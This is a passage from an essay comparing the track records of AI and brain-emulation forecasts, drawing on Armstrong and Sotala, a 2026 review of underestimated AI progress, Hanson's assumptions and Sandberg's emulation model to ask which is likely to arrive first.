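Plans that look sound can fail for this reason. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They were the best experts available, they had divided the problem sensibly into parts, and some had already built working computers. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that their forecast would have seemed the most reliable one at the time, but it turned out to be wildly wrong.

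Insight can also come sooner than people expect. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

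That result fits a wider pattern Todd found by comparing forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated the pace of progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said six months, a reader would have done well to expect six to eighteen.

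| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
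| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were more optimistic than most, but still far too low. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He blames two errors for many of his misses. When progress sped up in 2024, he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also expected scores to rise by equal amounts, although a rise from 2 to 4 percent may represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

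Hanson may have made a similar mistake when he assumed in *The Age of Em* that emulations would come before human-level AI. He based this partly on asking experienced AI researchers how far their own area had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent, which at a constant pace would leave human-level AI two to four centuries away. The weak point in this estimate was the assumption of a constant pace. Ten years after the book came out, AI is solving famous mathematical problems, while the most advanced emulations reproduce parts of a fly's behaviour, so emulations now look very unlikely to come first.

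Todd's comparison is limited evidence. It covers a short period, and his questions are closely related, so a single unexpected acceleration could have made nearly all of the forecasts too slow. It also shows that most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. People have underestimated what AI can do, but on this evidence they have not underestimated how fast it changes the economy, which is what the growth step is about.

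### Does one record say anything about the other?

There are too few cases to conclude that people predict brain copying too early, and they have predicted AI too late only in recent years. The brain-copying cases are mainly Markram's deadline and one date for computer hardware, and Sandberg's model won't get a real test for decades. The Dartmouth conference organisers' predictions about AI were too early, and so were the fifteen failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. Some recent AI predictions have also been too early. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI research speeding up dramatically during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

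The fact that AI improved faster than expected is not enough reason to expect the same of brain emulation. Companies were spending enormous sums on AI at the time, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Forecasters can learn little about a small research field from the progress of a heavily funded industry, unless the money moves into that field.

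AI could also speed up brain emulation more directly. It already helps to trace neurons, and better AI could design experiments or fit models to recordings. Sandberg's 2014 model did not include this effect, so rapid progress in AI is a reason to move his dates earlier, though it is hard to say by how much. Even with extremely capable AI, laboratories would still have to process real tissue, and they would want to practise on mice before destroying a human brain, which could easily take a year or more.

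### Which would come first?

Most current estimates put advanced AI well ahead of emulation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now place AGI in the 2030s. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. The 2023 respondents put the full automation of labour in 2116, a further 69 years away, which is hard to explain if machines can already do every task better. Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. They also point out that too few of the field's forecasts have been settled to show whose methods work.

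Sandberg's model is still the most explicit estimate of when emulation will arrive, and it gives only a 2.4 percent chance before 2040, even assuming emulation eventually arrives. People in the field seem to have noticed that AI is advancing faster. Schons took up brain emulation mainly hoping to make advanced AI safer, and writes that the speed of AI development has made him less sure emulation will help.

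This order of events changes what the original calculation is about. Suppose advanced AI has a 90 percent chance of arriving in the next few decades, and brain copying has only a 10 percent chance in the same period if AI doesn't arrive. Brain copying then raises the chance that at least one route works from 90 to 91 percent, and adds less than one percentage point to the growth forecast. Someone who cares only about growth could ignore the difficulties of scanning brains and concentrate on cheap copies, bottlenecks and whether AI can really do all the work. Those difficulties still matter to anyone who hopes to live on as software, because advanced AI would help them only if it also made it possible to measure a brain and copy it faithfully.
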